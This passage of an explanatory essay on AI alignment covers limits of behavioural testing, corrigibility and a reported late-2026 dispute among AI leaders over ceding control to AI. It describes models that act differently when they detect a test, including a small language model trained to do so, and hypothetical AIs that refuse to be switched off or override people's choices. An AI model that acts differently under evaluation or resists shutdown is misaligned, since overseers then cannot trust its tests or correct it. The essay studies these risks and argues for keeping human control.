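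The proof is short, because identical behaviour produces identical evidence. Its importance depends on whether such pairs of values are realistic. Santos-Grueiro describes a robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. Two different robots would pass every test. One always avoids the lava. The other tries to take as few steps as possible, and risks a shortcut whenever there are too few guardrails.

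Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary methods to train a small language model to comply whenever the prompt openly signalled a test, and to behave differently when the signal was less explicit. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often training produces one by accident.

The result does not contradict the two-question exam on the island. That exam works because Brown and colleagues assume that the same weights determine everything the robot does, so a few honest answers also predict its behaviour in situations the examiner never mentioned. Without that assumption, the answers give no information about those situations.

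Removing cues that reveal a test helps, because an AI can't behave differently in tests it can't recognise. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound of √(2*I*) on how much the probability of any action can differ between testing and use, where *I* measures how much the AI's observations reveal about whether it is being tested. Even when *I* is 0.005, which is less than 1% of the information needed to be certain, the bound allows a difference of 10 percentage points. Evidence from a network's internal activity might distinguish values that behaviour can't, but nobody has shown how to tell which internal features amount to lasting values.

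### People who don't want an aligned AI

Tegmark and Omohundro call alignment valuable but inadequate, because people can use openly available AI maliciously. In an assistance game with one human, the robot serves that person's preferences, so it would help a terrorist with terrorism. Russell hopes machines could filter out values incompatible with the general welfare. One suggestion adapts Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. A reward that gives no weight to other people fails this test, because if everyone pursued such a reward, nobody would get much of it.

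A filter of this kind might make one company's AI refuse to help the terrorist, but it wouldn't stop the terrorist from using another AI. Value alignment therefore has the same weakness its supporters see in restraints, because it doesn't affect other systems. Supporters can reply that aligned AI would help defend against those systems, but this works only if that AI is strong enough and defence isn't much harder than attack.

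Russell, the best-known advocate of provably beneficial AI, wants restraints on AI systems as well. He accepts that enforcement is a problem, given how badly people have done at containing malicious software. In his 2024 talk, he backs chips that won't run software without a proof of safety, which is also Tegmark and Omohundro's solution. He proposes "red lines" that developers would have to prove their systems won't cross, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers, with an off switch as a backup.

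### Corrigibility as a smaller target

Corrigibility lies between restraints and full value alignment. Like value alignment, it concerns what the AI is trying to do, but it doesn't require developers to capture everything people care about. Nayebi calls it an "amoral" target and represents it with five ranked scores, a much shorter list than all human values. The shorter list matters because, Nayebi argues, alignment becomes impractically complex when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

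The smaller target also guarantees less, because a corrigible AI can still do harm if its user approves. Nayebi proves that an AI can also be beneficial without being corrigible. Such an AI might improve people's lives while refusing to let them switch it off.

People who can't verify an AI's values have good reason to insist on corrigibility. Suppose that keeping the power to overrule an AI does 1 unit of harm if its values are right, because people will sometimes stop something good, and prevents 100 units of harm if its values are wrong. The power is then worth keeping unless the chance of wrong values is below about 1%. No existing test or inspection can justify about 99% confidence that a highly capable AI's values are right.

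### The November 2026 dispute

That calculation leaves open what people should do if someone proves that an AI shares their values. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders had clashed publicly over a related question, whether humans should willingly step aside. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, the view that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems was said to be common inside Anthropic.

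Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written days earlier that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future control would be "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports both remarks. Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and complained that some AI chief executives repeat slogans that AI is just a tool without changing their products.

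Amodei's argument against governance by AI doesn't depend on the AI having bad values. People have defended autocracy for thousands of years on the grounds that it makes better or faster decisions. Amodei doubts that it does, but argues that even if it did, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". On this view, people should keep the power to switch off an AI that governs better than they do, even if its values are proven right. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, may lose its reason to defer once it is certain what people want.

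A supporter of value alignment could answer that people value governing themselves, so an AI that shared their values would leave them in charge. That is true as long as the AI gives enough weight to self-government. If it decided that people would trade some control for longer lives, it might make the trade for them, whereas a corrigible AI would leave the decision to them.

Amodei distinguishes governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the AI industry is finding the two harder to separate. In February Amodei had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A hospital could let an AI run its anaesthesia and keep the right to take the work back. But if no anaesthetist there has worked without the AI in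 20 years, nobody can safely take over during an operation. To keep that option, the hospital would have to pay people to practise a job that the AI does better.
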